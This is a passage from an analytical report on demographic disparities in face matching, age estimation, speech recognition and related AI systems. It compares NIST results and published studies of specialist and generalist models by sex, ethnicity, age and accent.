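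The division between the two causes isn't perfect. Grother shows that very low resolution or a face turned away from the camera can also raise false matches. Critics have faulted NIST for using images that are too clean to represent real deployments, and that criticism is fair for false non-matches. For false matches, NIST answers that the disparities appear even in good photographs, and that bad photography might increase or reduce them depending on the algorithm.

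An organisation that replaces its face matcher but keeps its cameras should watch false matches most closely. Differences in the false match rate (FMR) between groups come largely from the model, so the new model will have its own. A better model may also reject fewer genuine users because it can handle dim or blurred pictures, but better cameras could achieve some of that with the old model.

### NIST's running table

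NIST has continued the tests and publishes the results in a table with a row for each one-to-one algorithm, which compares one photograph with another. The false-match columns use high-quality frontal portraits, paired by sex, age group and region of birth as described earlier. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The table includes the summary measures, the best and worst rates among the 50 groups, and columns that show which groups have worse rates. For example, one column compares the rates for people born in East Africa and people born in Eastern Europe, using a geometric mean over ten combinations of age and sex.

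Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which a leading commercial algorithm had a false match rate about a hundred times higher when the two people shared age, sex and race than when the researchers paired people at random. When a vendor quotes an error rate for random pairs, it therefore applies to impostors who make no effort to choose the passport of someone similar.

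The false-non-match columns come from a different test, in which NIST compares medium-quality airport entry photographs with good portraits, breaks the results down by region of birth alone, and uses a stricter threshold, set at an overall FMR of 0.00001. Each row therefore gives results for the same algorithm at two different thresholds. Comparing 50 groups instead of a few regions also tends to widen the measured spread, so the design probably explains part of the contrast between the two kinds of error. It can't explain all of it, because the 2019 study found the same contrast with other groupings.

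In July 2022 NIST proposed ways of summarising the table in a second report, NISTIR 8429. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the worst group's FNMR was almost always between 1 and 2 times the geometric mean of all groups. The same ratio for FMR ranged from slightly over 6 to more than 300, depending on the algorithm. Corsight, an Israeli vendor, announced that its FMRs were equal for the Black and white test groups, among both men and women. In that month's table, its FNMR was nearly even across groups, at 1.01 times the geometric mean, but its worst group's FMR was 20.63 times the mean. The announcement and the table can both be correct because the table covers many more groups.

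Figures from June 2024 show how much the most accurate algorithms differ in their false match rates for the groups they serve worst. Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias* describes a comparison by Paravision, an American vendor, of the 25 companies with the lowest overall FNMR in NIST's table. Paravision's *A Critical Choice* gives the company's FMR for its worst-served group as 0.00086, or one false match in about 1,160 comparisons. That is nearly 29 times the rate that the nominal threshold implies. The next best company's figure was more than five times Paravision's, or worse than one in 233, and the highest among the 25 was more than 24 times Paravision's, or worse than one in 49. Paravision chose a measure on which it came first, but the ranking rests on NIST's data.

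Grother examines in detail one algorithm that Innovatrics, a Slovak company, submitted in March 2023. At the same nominal threshold, it falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The oldest Nigerian women were some 220 times as likely as the young Polish men to match a stranger of their own age group, sex and country. Testing by sex alone, or by country alone, would have averaged out much of this difference.

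In 2019, NIST expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller differentials because they make fewer errors. This has largely held for false non-matches. For false matches, however, the 24-fold range among 25 accurate vendors shows that a low overall error rate does not reliably predict results for the worst-served group.

### How one-to-many search magnifies a disparity

Many systems compare a face with everyone in a database, called a gallery, instead of with one other photograph. The relevant error is then the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that nevertheless return someone above the threshold. If the system simply performs N separate comparisons, then:

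FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR, when N × FMR is small

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, one innocent visitor in 2,000 will trigger an alarm. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino can expect five false alarms.

In a second example from NIST, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and the system never confuses a woman with a man. The two rates differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but a woman who is not in the gallery has an 18% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for such a man. For 1,000 of these searches in each group, the simple approximation gives about 200 false alarms for women and 8 for men.

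Searching the gallery makes the gap between women's and men's chances of a false match much larger, but the ratio falls from 100 to about 23 because the gallery contains fewer women. If the proportions were reversed, a woman's chance of a false match would be about 55% and a man's 0.2%, a ratio of about 275. The same algorithm can therefore produce very different disparities in two databases, and a group over-represented in a police gallery faces a higher risk for that reason alone. The small error rates that the Security Industry Association points to also stay small only while the system makes few comparisons.

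NIST also tests search algorithms. It searches a gallery of 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 adults from four regions, using 858,098 better photographs from application offices. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return a match, is 0.2% for Eastern European women. At that setting, one algorithm's FPIR was about 200 times higher for East Asian women, or roughly 40%. A second algorithm's FPIR was about 19 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European women. A third algorithm's FPIR for every group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women.

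The make-up of the gallery also distorts these ratios. It holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each group's FPIR by the number of its members in the gallery, an approximation that NIST uses, reduces the factor of 200 to about 60 and raises the factor of 19 to about 50. The first two algorithms' false positive rates per comparison may therefore be almost equally uneven across these groups.

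The approximation fails for algorithms that do more than repeat one-to-one comparisons. Some adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search, so that a face resembling many people in the gallery does not automatically match several of them. Others organize the gallery so that most comparisons are unnecessary. In the 2019 study, a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives between groups. NIST reported higher false positives for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, but found that the most equitable search algorithms were among the most accurate. A buyer who replaces one of these algorithms therefore risks losing both its accuracy and its similar false positive rates across groups.

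An operator can also raise the threshold until the worst-served group's false positive rate is acceptable, though the system will then miss more true matches. Investigators can't do this if they use no threshold and instead request a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. The system then returns 50 candidates whether or not the person is in the gallery, so the FPIR is 100% for every group and only the human who reviews the list can reject a false match. Some of the wrongful arrests discussed later began with such a review.

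### Older baselines for gender labels, speech, X-rays and household objects

The most famous error rates for faces come from gender classification rather than face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and graded each face by skin type. The products mislabelled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Grother and colleagues complain that people widely cite such studies as evidence about face recognition, which the studies did not test. A gender classifier chooses between two labels for one picture, whereas a face matcher compares two pictures and has no built-in category for sex.

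*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the 2018 test and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Publicity from the first audit probably helped reduce the errors, though the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of ordinary product development. The companies replaced the products tested in 2018 within about a year, so comparing a generalist model with the 2018 figures means comparing it with outdated products.

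*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The researchers matched the excerpts by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a ratio of about 1.8. The rate was highest for Black men, at 41%. The gap remained when the researchers compared short phrases that speakers of both groups had said in identical words, so differences in grammar could not explain it. They concluded that the systems had trouble with Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, probably because the systems' training included too few recordings of Black speakers. Region may account for some of the difference, because all the white speakers came from California and most of the Black speakers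 came from the eastern United States.

Nobody can now repeat that test on the same products. Amazon, for example, has since rebuilt its transcription service on a foundation model. But narrow recognisers still make more errors for some groups than for others. In the earlier worked example, Wav2Vec2-large had a gap almost as large as the one in that test.

The chest X-ray baseline comes from research models rather than products. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained standard image classifiers on three large public American collections, separately and combined, totalling more than 700,000 images. They measured underdiagnosis by counting how often a classifier gave the label "no finding" to a patient with a recorded disease. Underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people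 on low incomes. It was often more common still among patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Race and insurance data came from only one of the three collections, so those findings rest on less data than the ones for age and sex.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the experiment could not establish that the algorithms underdiagnosed patients. The test and training images came from the same collections, so they shared any bias in the labels. If doctors or the software that extracted labels from their reports had made more mistakes for one group, the error rates measured for that group would be wrong. Differences between groups in how common or severe disease was could have had a similar effect. The classifiers may still have treated patients unequally, but a hospital should not use the measured gaps as a precise target for a foundation model to beat, particularly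 if it tests that model on the same labels.

For everyday objects, the error disparities are between households. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested cloud services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai as they stood in February 2019, along with one model trained only on public data. The test images came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each family's monthly income adjusted for local prices. The study excluded abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 117 kinds of object. A system succeeded on a photograph if a human judge accepted any of its top five labels.

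For all six systems, accuracy was about 10% lower on items from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on items from homes with incomes above $3,500. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Several services identified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as kinds of food. DeVries and colleagues suggest that soap, spices and other items look different in poorer homes or appear in unfamiliar settings, as when a toothbrush is kept in a house without a bathroom. They also found that three popular image collections contained few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and that their makers had gathered images by searching for English words.

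Some of the income gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes names an object by its purpose. For example, a pot used to keep food cool is labeled a refrigerator, so a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong. The judges all lived in the United States, which could also have affected the results, but DeVries and colleagues believe the effect was very small. A general model that can follow instructions might do better if the user asked what an object is for, but that would be an easier question than the one these services had to answer.

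### What a generalist has to match

These studies measured disparities in particular systems on particular dates. They do not show how a general model would have performed on the same people, because the older studies tested no general models and NIST tests the algorithms that face recognition developers choose to submit. Specialist face recognition algorithms also vary too much to provide a single baseline. A general model that produced ten times as many false matches for one group as for another would have a smaller disparity than some of the algorithms in NIST's tests and a much larger one than others.

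Running NIST's test on a prompted model would also be slow. To observe about 100 false matches at Paravision's worst-group rate, a tester needs some 116,000 pairs from that group. Using the same number for each of 50 groups would take 5.8 million pairs. Öztürk and colleagues reported 10,000 comparisons in about 20 days, and at that speed one graphics processor would need almost 32 years. Comparisons of specialists with prompted models therefore use far fewer pairs and looser thresholds, at which the largest disparities NIST found may not be visible.

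## Face matching and age estimation: specialists and generalists compared

In face matching, specialists find far more true matches than generalists at the same false match rate (FMR). In age estimation, however, prompted generalists make smaller errors than almost every specialist that researchers can freely download. There is less evidence on how errors differ between population groups in either task, because the studies that tested both kinds of system on the same faces did not report errors by sex or ethnicity.

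### Matching accuracy on the same photographs

Sony and colleagues compared 35 open generalists with AdaFace and ArcFace, two openly available face specialists. They measured the similarity between two embeddings from each generalist's image encoder, as a specialist system does, instead of prompting the model. This avoids the coarse scores that prompted models often return.

The largest test used 250,000 photographs of 50,000 people, divided by person into five equal sets. At a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in 10,000 (a false match rate of 0.01%), AdaFace found 99.29% of true matches. The best generalist, the vision-language model BLIP-2, found 50.21%, so it missed about 70 times as many. At a threshold ten times stricter, the figures were 98.31% and 37.62%. None of the people appeared in the specialists' training data, but AdaFace was trained on pictures of other people from the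 same web collection, which may have helped it a little.

Sony and colleagues did not break these figures down by group, but a system that misses half of all true matches must miss at least half of those in at least one group. AdaFace misses under 1% of true matches on average.

Cropping can reverse the ranking of specialist and generalist face matchers. Sony and colleagues cropped each picture in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 web photographs, to three sizes. On tightly cropped faces, the specialist AdaFace found 99.1% of true matches at a false match rate of 0.01%, while the generalist OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, found 65.0%. On the full pictures with background, AdaFace fell to 77.3% and OpenCLIP rose to 81.7%. A tester who gave both systems whole photographs would conclude that the generalist was the better matcher, although specialist systems normally crop the face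 first.

The 50,000-person test used tight crops, which suit specialist models. Looser crops would probably not have closed the gap with general models, because a moderately looser crop raised BLIP-2's score by only three percentage points on the smaller collection. Cropping could still affect disparities between groups, because a matcher that relies on hair and clothing may well fail more often for people who change their hairstyle or cover their hair. Sony and colleagues did not test this.

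### Combining both scores

An organisation can also keep its specialist and add a generalist. In score-level fusion, both models score the same pair of faces, and software combines the scores before applying the threshold. Sony and colleagues tested this on IJB-C, a benchmark in which each side of a comparison is a set of photographs and video frames of one person. At a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in a million, AdaFace alone found 73.2% of true matches, BLIP-2 alone found 61.9%, and the two combined found 85.8%. The models probably make different mistakes because AdaFace learned from tight crops of faces, while BLIP-2 draws on what surrounds them.

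The gain depends on the two models and on the photographs. ArcFace alone did better than AdaFace at that threshold, and adding BLIP-2 raised its score by less than three points. On another benchmark, IJB-S, adding CLIP to AdaFace reduced the share of true matches found from 87.4% to 66.1%. CLIP alone found only 5.9%, so its scores mostly added noise. Fusion could narrow disparities if the generalist recovers missed matches in the groups where the specialist is least accurate, or widen them if it mostly helps other groups. A buyer would have to measure the effect on each group and set a new threshold for the merged score.

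Developers can also fine-tune a foundation model. Sony and colleagues cite work by Chettaoui and colleagues in which a fine-tuned foundation model matched faces better than a model trained from scratch when labelled faces were scarce. That result concerns accuracy, so a developer would still have to check whether the tuning helped every ethnic group equally.

GPT-4o's perfect score on 200 pairs, described earlier, is weak evidence against the specialists' lead. Although GPT-4o, with a neutral prompt, corrected all 100 of AdaFace's mistakes in that set, Sony and colleagues designed the test to judge explanations, not accuracy. The photographs also show public figures and have been online for years, so GPT-4o may have recognised some of the people instead of comparing their faces. A border agency can't rely on such recognition for ordinary travellers.

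### Errors by ethnicity in prompted models

Öztürk and colleagues reported errors by group for prompted models. They tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the large commercial models that many organisations would buy. Eight gave usable scores, including FaceLLM-8B, a vision-language model that its developers fine-tuned for face analysis.

The tests used a sample of IJB-C and a second benchmark, Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 pairs for each of four ethnic groups. The table gives each group's equal error rate (EER) in per cent, with the threshold set separately for each group.

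| Model | IJB-C: African | White | East Asian | South Asian | RFW: African | White | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 35.3 | 27.9 | 21.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.3 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 39.6 | 34.6 | 24.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 32.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 8.8 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 42.0 | 34.5 | 29.0 | 34.6 |
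| Valley2 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 19.9 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.6 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 23.5 | 49.0 | 41.7 | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 32.7 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 29.8 | 35.8 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 53.3 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 48.4 |

On the IJB-C test, white faces had the highest error rate in five of the eight models. On RFW, African faces had the highest in all eight. Öztürk and colleagues say the IJB-C result is the opposite of what researchers usually report for specialist systems. But they did not run a specialist on the same pairs, so they cannot rule out that the sample's photographs of white people are harder to match, in which case a specialist would also do worst on them. The reversal on RFW makes this explanation more plausible, because only the test changed.

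The IJB-C differences are also small in absolute terms. FaceLLM-8B's error rate of 4.7% for African faces amounts to about 31 mistakes in 670 comparisons, compared with 37 at its rate for white faces. The agreement between five models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them scored the same sampled pairs. The RFW result is stronger evidence, with thousands of pairs per group and a 14-percentage-point difference between FaceLLM-8B's rates for African and East Asian faces.

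All the models did worse on RFW than on IJB-C. Öztürk and colleagues attribute this to the number of pictures. Each side of a comparison has an average of about 20 pictures in IJB-C and fewer than four in RFW. The models score every pairing and average the results, so having more pictures cancels out more of the random error. RFW is closer to many identity checks, which compare one live picture with one document.

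Giving each group its own threshold also makes the disparities look smaller than they would be in use. With one threshold for everyone, set at the overall EER on RFW, FaceLLM-8B accepted roughly 61% of impostor pairs in the worst group and 13% in the best. These false match rates differ by 48 percentage points, a ratio of 4.8.

Disparities in false matches also grew as the threshold became stricter. On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B's ratio between ethnic groups was 1.5 at the EER threshold and 4.9 at an FMR of 1%. Its ratio between the sexes rose from 1.02 to 1.5 at the same two thresholds, and to 2.1 at an FMR of 0.1%. These last ratios are based on few false matches, but they suggest that near-equality between men and women at a loose threshold is a poor guide to the disparity at a threshold that a border agency would accept. Women had the higher EER in seven of the eight models, by at most 3.8 points.

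Fine-tuning for faces improved accuracy more than it reduced disparity. FaceLLM-8B had lower error rates than Qwen2-VL-7B, the next most accurate model, for every ethnic group on both benchmarks. On RFW, however, the difference between its worst and best groups was 14.0 points, compared with 15.2 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Because the two are separate models, this comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Ovis1.5-8B, which performed near chance, had the most equal false match rates on RFW, an example of the low-accuracy parity described earlier.

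Öztürk et al. and Sony et al. both used IJB-C, so their results can be roughly compared. At an FMR of 0.1%, the best prompted model found 26% of true matches. At a tenth of that FMR, AdaFace, a specialist, found 95%, and the embeddings of CLIP, a generalist, found 87%. The two studies used different pairs and different generalists, but the large gap suggests that asking a model for a similarity score in words loses much of the information its image encoder has captured. An organisation that wants to match faces with a generalist should therefore try comparing embeddings before it tries prompting.

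Specialist systems also have error disparities between population groups. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that these disparities remain in NIST's latest face-matching results.

### A commercial generalist by race and sex

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested whether four omnimodal models, which accept text, images, audio and video, could tell if two photographs showed the same person. The photographs came from a collection balanced across four racial groups and both sexes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model, answered correctly 90.0% of the time. The three smaller open models, Gemma 3n, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal, scored between 69.5% and 75.8%.

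Gemini was right for 94.5% of pairs of Black women and the same share of pairs of white men, but for only 80.1% of pairs of Asian women. Its accuracy for Asian men was 91.1%, so a combined result for Asian people would have hidden most of the problem. Qwen was also least accurate for Asian women, while Gemma and Phi-4 were least accurate for Indian women.

The more accurate models had smaller gaps in error rate between groups, but not smaller ratios. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 14 percentage points for Gemini, 18 for Gemma and 26 for Phi-4. Gemini's error rate for Asian women was 3.6 times its lowest rate, while the equivalent ratio was 2.0 for Gemma and 2.4 for Phi-4. The newer speech recognisers in the earlier worked example showed the same pattern.

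Elobaid did not test a specialist system for comparison and reports using about 120 samples per group, which leaves margins of error of several percentage points. Accuracy also combines false matches with false non-matches, so it is unclear whether Gemini mistook different Asian women for the same person, as some specialist systems do, or failed to match two images of the same woman.

### Age estimation, where generalists lead

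Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, tested 22 specialists and 12 commercial and open generalists on the same photographs. They drew 1,100 pictures from eight public collections and asked each generalist to give the person's age as a single whole number. The generalists' mean absolute error averaged 5.65 years, and the specialists' averaged 9.88. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the lowest error, 4.32 years. The best specialist, MiVOLO, came third with 5.10, and generalists took every other place in the top 13.

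Part of the difference comes from four weak specialists that could only sort faces into eight or nine broad age brackets, and whose errors averaged 15 years. Without them, the specialists' average error falls to 8.74 years, and the ten best specialists averaged 7.48. MiVOLO, a specialist that uses the body as well as the face, had a lower average error than ten of the twelve generalists.

Captions may explain why general training helps so much more with age estimation than with face matching. Ren and colleagues suggest that models learn about age from words such as "toddler", "college student" and "grandmother" in image captions. Captions rarely help a model separate people who look alike. A generalist can also use clues to age from clothing and surroundings. But Ren and colleagues point out that it may also "cheat" by recognising a celebrity whose age it has learned. Several of the collections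 consist of celebrity photographs, and generalists had their largest advantage on two of these. On mugshot-style pictures, the best generalist's error was 3.75 years and MiVOLO's was 4.02.

For age checks, the direction of the error matters more than its average size. Ren and colleagues calculated:

False-adult rate = minors estimated to be 18 or over ÷ all minors

The share of minors classified as adults was 16% to 29% for the listed generalists, 21% for MiVOLO, and between 39% and 100% for most other specialists. The percentages imply that the sample had about 104 minors. ByteDance's Seed-1.6, the best generalist, therefore classified 17 of them as adults, compared with 20 for Gemini 3 Flash and 22 for MiVOLO. These differences are too small to rank the three. The collections also include small children, whom few systems mistake for adults, so the rates for 16- and 17-year-olds alone would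 probably be higher.

The fixed cut-off of 18 puts some specialists at a disadvantage. SSR-Net classed everyone, including every minor, as an adult. If such a system overestimates everyone's age by several years, a higher cut-off could correct much of the problem without retraining. Another specialist, FaceXFormer, classed only 2% of minors as adults but also classed half of adults as minors.

### Which specialists and which groups the age test left out

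Ren and colleagues included only specialists whose trained weights anyone can download, which ruled out 7 of the 29 they first considered. Some specialists, trained and tested under other conditions, have published age errors as low as 2 to 3 years on single datasets. The study also tested no commercial age-check products. Its results therefore support replacing a free specialist with a good generalist, but not replacing a commercial one.

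The results show errors by age, but not by sex, ethnicity or skin tone. The best generalists were off by less than 3 years for people aged 20 to 34, by 4 to 6 years for people aged 35 to 64, and by 5 to 10 years for children under 5 and people aged 65 and over. Specialists were often off by more than 10 years for people aged 35 to 64, so switching to generalists would usually reduce the disparity affecting that group as well as the average error. Children under 5 and people aged 65 and over would still be at a disadvantage.

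One of the eight collections, AFAD, contains only Asian faces. Two specialists had the lowest errors on it, Mivialab-Age at 4.69 years and MiVOLO at 4.77. The best generalist had an error of 5.22 years, and 11 of the 12 generalists did worse on AFAD than on average across all eight collections. These results are a good reason to test generalists separately on Asian faces before switching to one. They do not show that generalists are biased against Asian people, because the AFAD test used only 100 pictures, and ages and image quality differ between collections.

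### Commercial age estimators by sex and region

NIST's age-estimation tests cover many of the commercial specialist systems that Ren and colleagues left out. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of age estimators on about 11 million government photographs. NIST has since updated the report, and the August 2025 version gives results for 33 algorithms by sex and by six regions of birth, which stand in for ethnicity.

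On portraits from immigration offices, almost every algorithm had its largest MAE for people born in East or West Africa, and most had their smallest for Eastern European men. An algorithm from Regula, one of the most accurate vendors, had an error of 1.6 years for Eastern European men and 3.3 years for West African women. For an Innovatrics algorithm, the figures were 1.8 and 4.2 years. Errors were also generally larger for women than for men.

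The differences between groups are much larger for decisions at a threshold than for MAE. Under the Challenge 25 policy, a shop accepts anyone whose estimated age is 25 or over and asks everyone else for identification. A false positive is a minor whom the system places at 25 or above. In the table below, the Innovatrics algorithm's MAE is 1.7 times as high for East African women as for Eastern European women, but its false positive rate is more than eight times as high for East African 17-year-old girls as for Eastern European girls of the same age.

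| Innovatrics algorithm, office portraits | East Africa | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, women | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| MAE, men | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Girls aged 17 placed at 25 or over | 17% | 2% |
| Boys aged 17 placed at 25 or over | 2% | 0% |

Across ages 14 to 17, girls had a higher false positive rate than boys with 30 of the 33 algorithms. Regional patterns varied more from one algorithm to another. With one algorithm from Dermalog, 31% of 17-year-old Eastern European girls passed as 25 or over, compared with 11% of East African girls. A new version of an algorithm can also reduce errors for one group but not another. Between two versions of Neurotechnology's algorithm, the rate for 17-year-old East African boys fell from 76% to 12%, while the rate for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%.

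These rates cannot be compared directly with the generalists' false-adult rates, because NIST's test counts an estimate for a 17-year-old as an error only if it is at least eight years too high, whereas one extra year is enough in the test by Ren and colleagues. Average errors are only slightly easier to compare. For people aged 18 to 24, the best commercial specialists in NIST's test had an MAE of about 2 years on mugshots and office portraits. The best generalists had an MAE of less than 3 years for people aged 20 to 34, but on different photographs. On these figures, a generalist has no clear advantage over a good commercial specialist, and it may be worse.

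Commercial specialists are also improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and disparities fell among the algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results. Innovatrics, for example, had brought its error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. But no vendor leads in every case. Singal's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (September 2026) reports that rankings changed with demographics, the weight given to different ages, image resolution and the age threshold. A buyer comparing a generalist with a specialist must therefore first specify the age threshold and the customers' age range.

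### What is known about generalists' age errors by group

Elobaid's study also tested age estimation, counting an answer as correct if it was within five years of the person's age. On one collection, Qwen 2.5 Omni was correct for 67% of people in their thirties and 8% of people aged 70 or over. Much of this gap arose because the model often repeated the same round numbers. It guessed exactly 30 for 68% of the people in their thirties and exactly 60 for 65% of those aged 70 or over. A model that repeats a few round numbers will look accurate for any group whose ages are close to them.

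Gemini's accuracy was more even on that collection, between 40% and 66% for every age group. On a second collection, it was correct for 88% of people aged 18 to 29 but only 40% of those in their thirties. How even the model's accuracy appears can therefore depend on the test. Elobaid did not report age errors by sex or ethnicity.

*VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision. It mentions disparities between demographic groups without giving figures for them, but it does report the direction of the errors. On FG-NET, which has 1,002 pictures of 82 people, GPT-4o's mean absolute error was 3.7 years and its estimates were on average 3.3 years too low, so nearly all of the error was underestimation. On UTKFace, which has a wider range of ages, the average underestimate was only 1.4 years. Underestimation is the safer error in an age check,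 but if the model underestimated the ages of some groups by more, adults in those groups would have to show identification more often.

*Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) measures how readily models attribute personality traits to people, although Ren and colleagues cite it as an audit of age recognition. Malik and colleagues showed five open vision-language models 5,010 photographs and asked whether each person had each of 100 traits, such as honesty, violence or kindness, using five wordings of each question. Their GRAS score is the number of traits, averaged over sex, race, age and skin tone, for which a model's probability of answering "yes" differs significantly between groups under at least one wording. All five models scored at least 98 out of 100.

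That score shows that differences are widespread, but not that they are large. With thousands of pictures, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Testing five wordings also makes chance findings more likely, so a model with no real bias could score up to about 23 if the tests were independent. The direction of the differences is more worrying. For the second-darkest of ten skin tones, every model answered "yes" more often than its own average for at least 90% of the negative traits.

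These results are relevant to the risk, described earlier, that users will ask a generalist for judgements no specialist would return, such as whether a traveller looks dishonest. They do not show who will have more false matches or wrong age estimates.

Malik and colleagues also found that rewording a question without changing its meaning significantly changed the models' answers. The studies by Öztürk and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues each used a single prompt, so a different wording could change their error rates, and possibly which groups fared worst.

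## Speech recognition: narrow models, Whisper and language-model decoders compared

The evidence is more direct for speech recognition than for face matching, because researchers have run older and newer recognisers on the same recordings and reported errors by group. The newer systems make far fewer errors for Black Americans and for people with Indian accents. The gaps between groups are usually smaller in percentage points, but the ratios between their error rates don't reliably shrink. Some newer systems also write fluent sentences that nobody spoke, more often for people who pause a lot.

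### From sound to text in three designs

The simplest design, used by Wav2Vec2-large, is an encoder with no language model, so no part of it represents which words usually follow others. A neural network divides the recording into frames of a few hundredths of a second and gives each frame a probability for every letter and for a blank. The system takes the most likely symbol in each frame, merges repeats and drops the blanks, so c, c, blank, a, t, t becomes "cat". The network learned the general features of speech from about 60,000 hours of audio without transcripts, then learned to convert speech to letters from 960 hours of transcribed audio.

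Whisper adds a decoder, which produces the transcript one piece of a word at a time, using the encoder's description of the sound and the text it has already produced. OpenAI trained the encoder and decoder together on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, so the decoder learned a language prior from the transcripts. Whisper is a domain foundation model because its training is broad but confined to speech.

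The newest design connects an audio encoder to a large language model. A small network called the projector converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model normally receives words, and the language model then writes the transcript. Some systems compress the audio heavily before it reaches the language model. IBM's Granite-Speech uses a module called a Q-former to summarise each stretch of audio in a few vectors, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR passes on more detail. Developers tune these systems for transcription, so they are specialist systems that contain a general-purpose language model.

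### What a language prior can repair or overwrite

A recogniser has to weigh how well some words fit the sound against how likely those words are in the first place:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

Suppose a speaker's "ship" sounds like "sheep", and the sound alone favours "sheep" by 3 to 1. If the prior favours "the ship left the harbour" by 100 to 1, the system writes the right word. Now suppose a speaker of African American English says "she working today", omitting "is" as the dialect's grammar allows. The sound favours the correct transcript by 3 to 1, but if the prior favours "she's working today" by 20 to 1, the combined odds favour the wrong transcript by about 7 to 1. The same trade-off applies to Whisper and the newer systems, although they don't calculate the two factors separately. A stronger prior should therefore help most when an accent changes sounds but not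 grammar, and do the most harm when a dialect has its own grammar.

### Nine recognisers on the same recordings

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine openly available models on about 43,000 recordings. About 16,400 came from Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, and the rest came from Fair-Speech. The table gives word error rates (WER) in per cent. Each ratio is the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's, across seven ethnic groups or six accents.

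| Model | Black | White | Ethnicity ratio | Indian accent | US accent | Accent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No language model* | | | | | | |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6 | 26.3 | 1.58 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.13 |
| *Prior from transcripts* | | | | | | |
| Whisper-small | 18.6 | 10.5 | 4.04 | 17.6 | 11.5 | 3.23 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4 | 9.8 | 3.28 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 3.15 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 3.13 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 5.34 |
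| *Large language model as decoder* | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0 | 3.0 | 3.68 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 3.03 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 1.82 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7 | 4.9 | 3.47 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 2.00 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4 | 10.0 | 2.53 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 3.30 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.28 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 3.74 |

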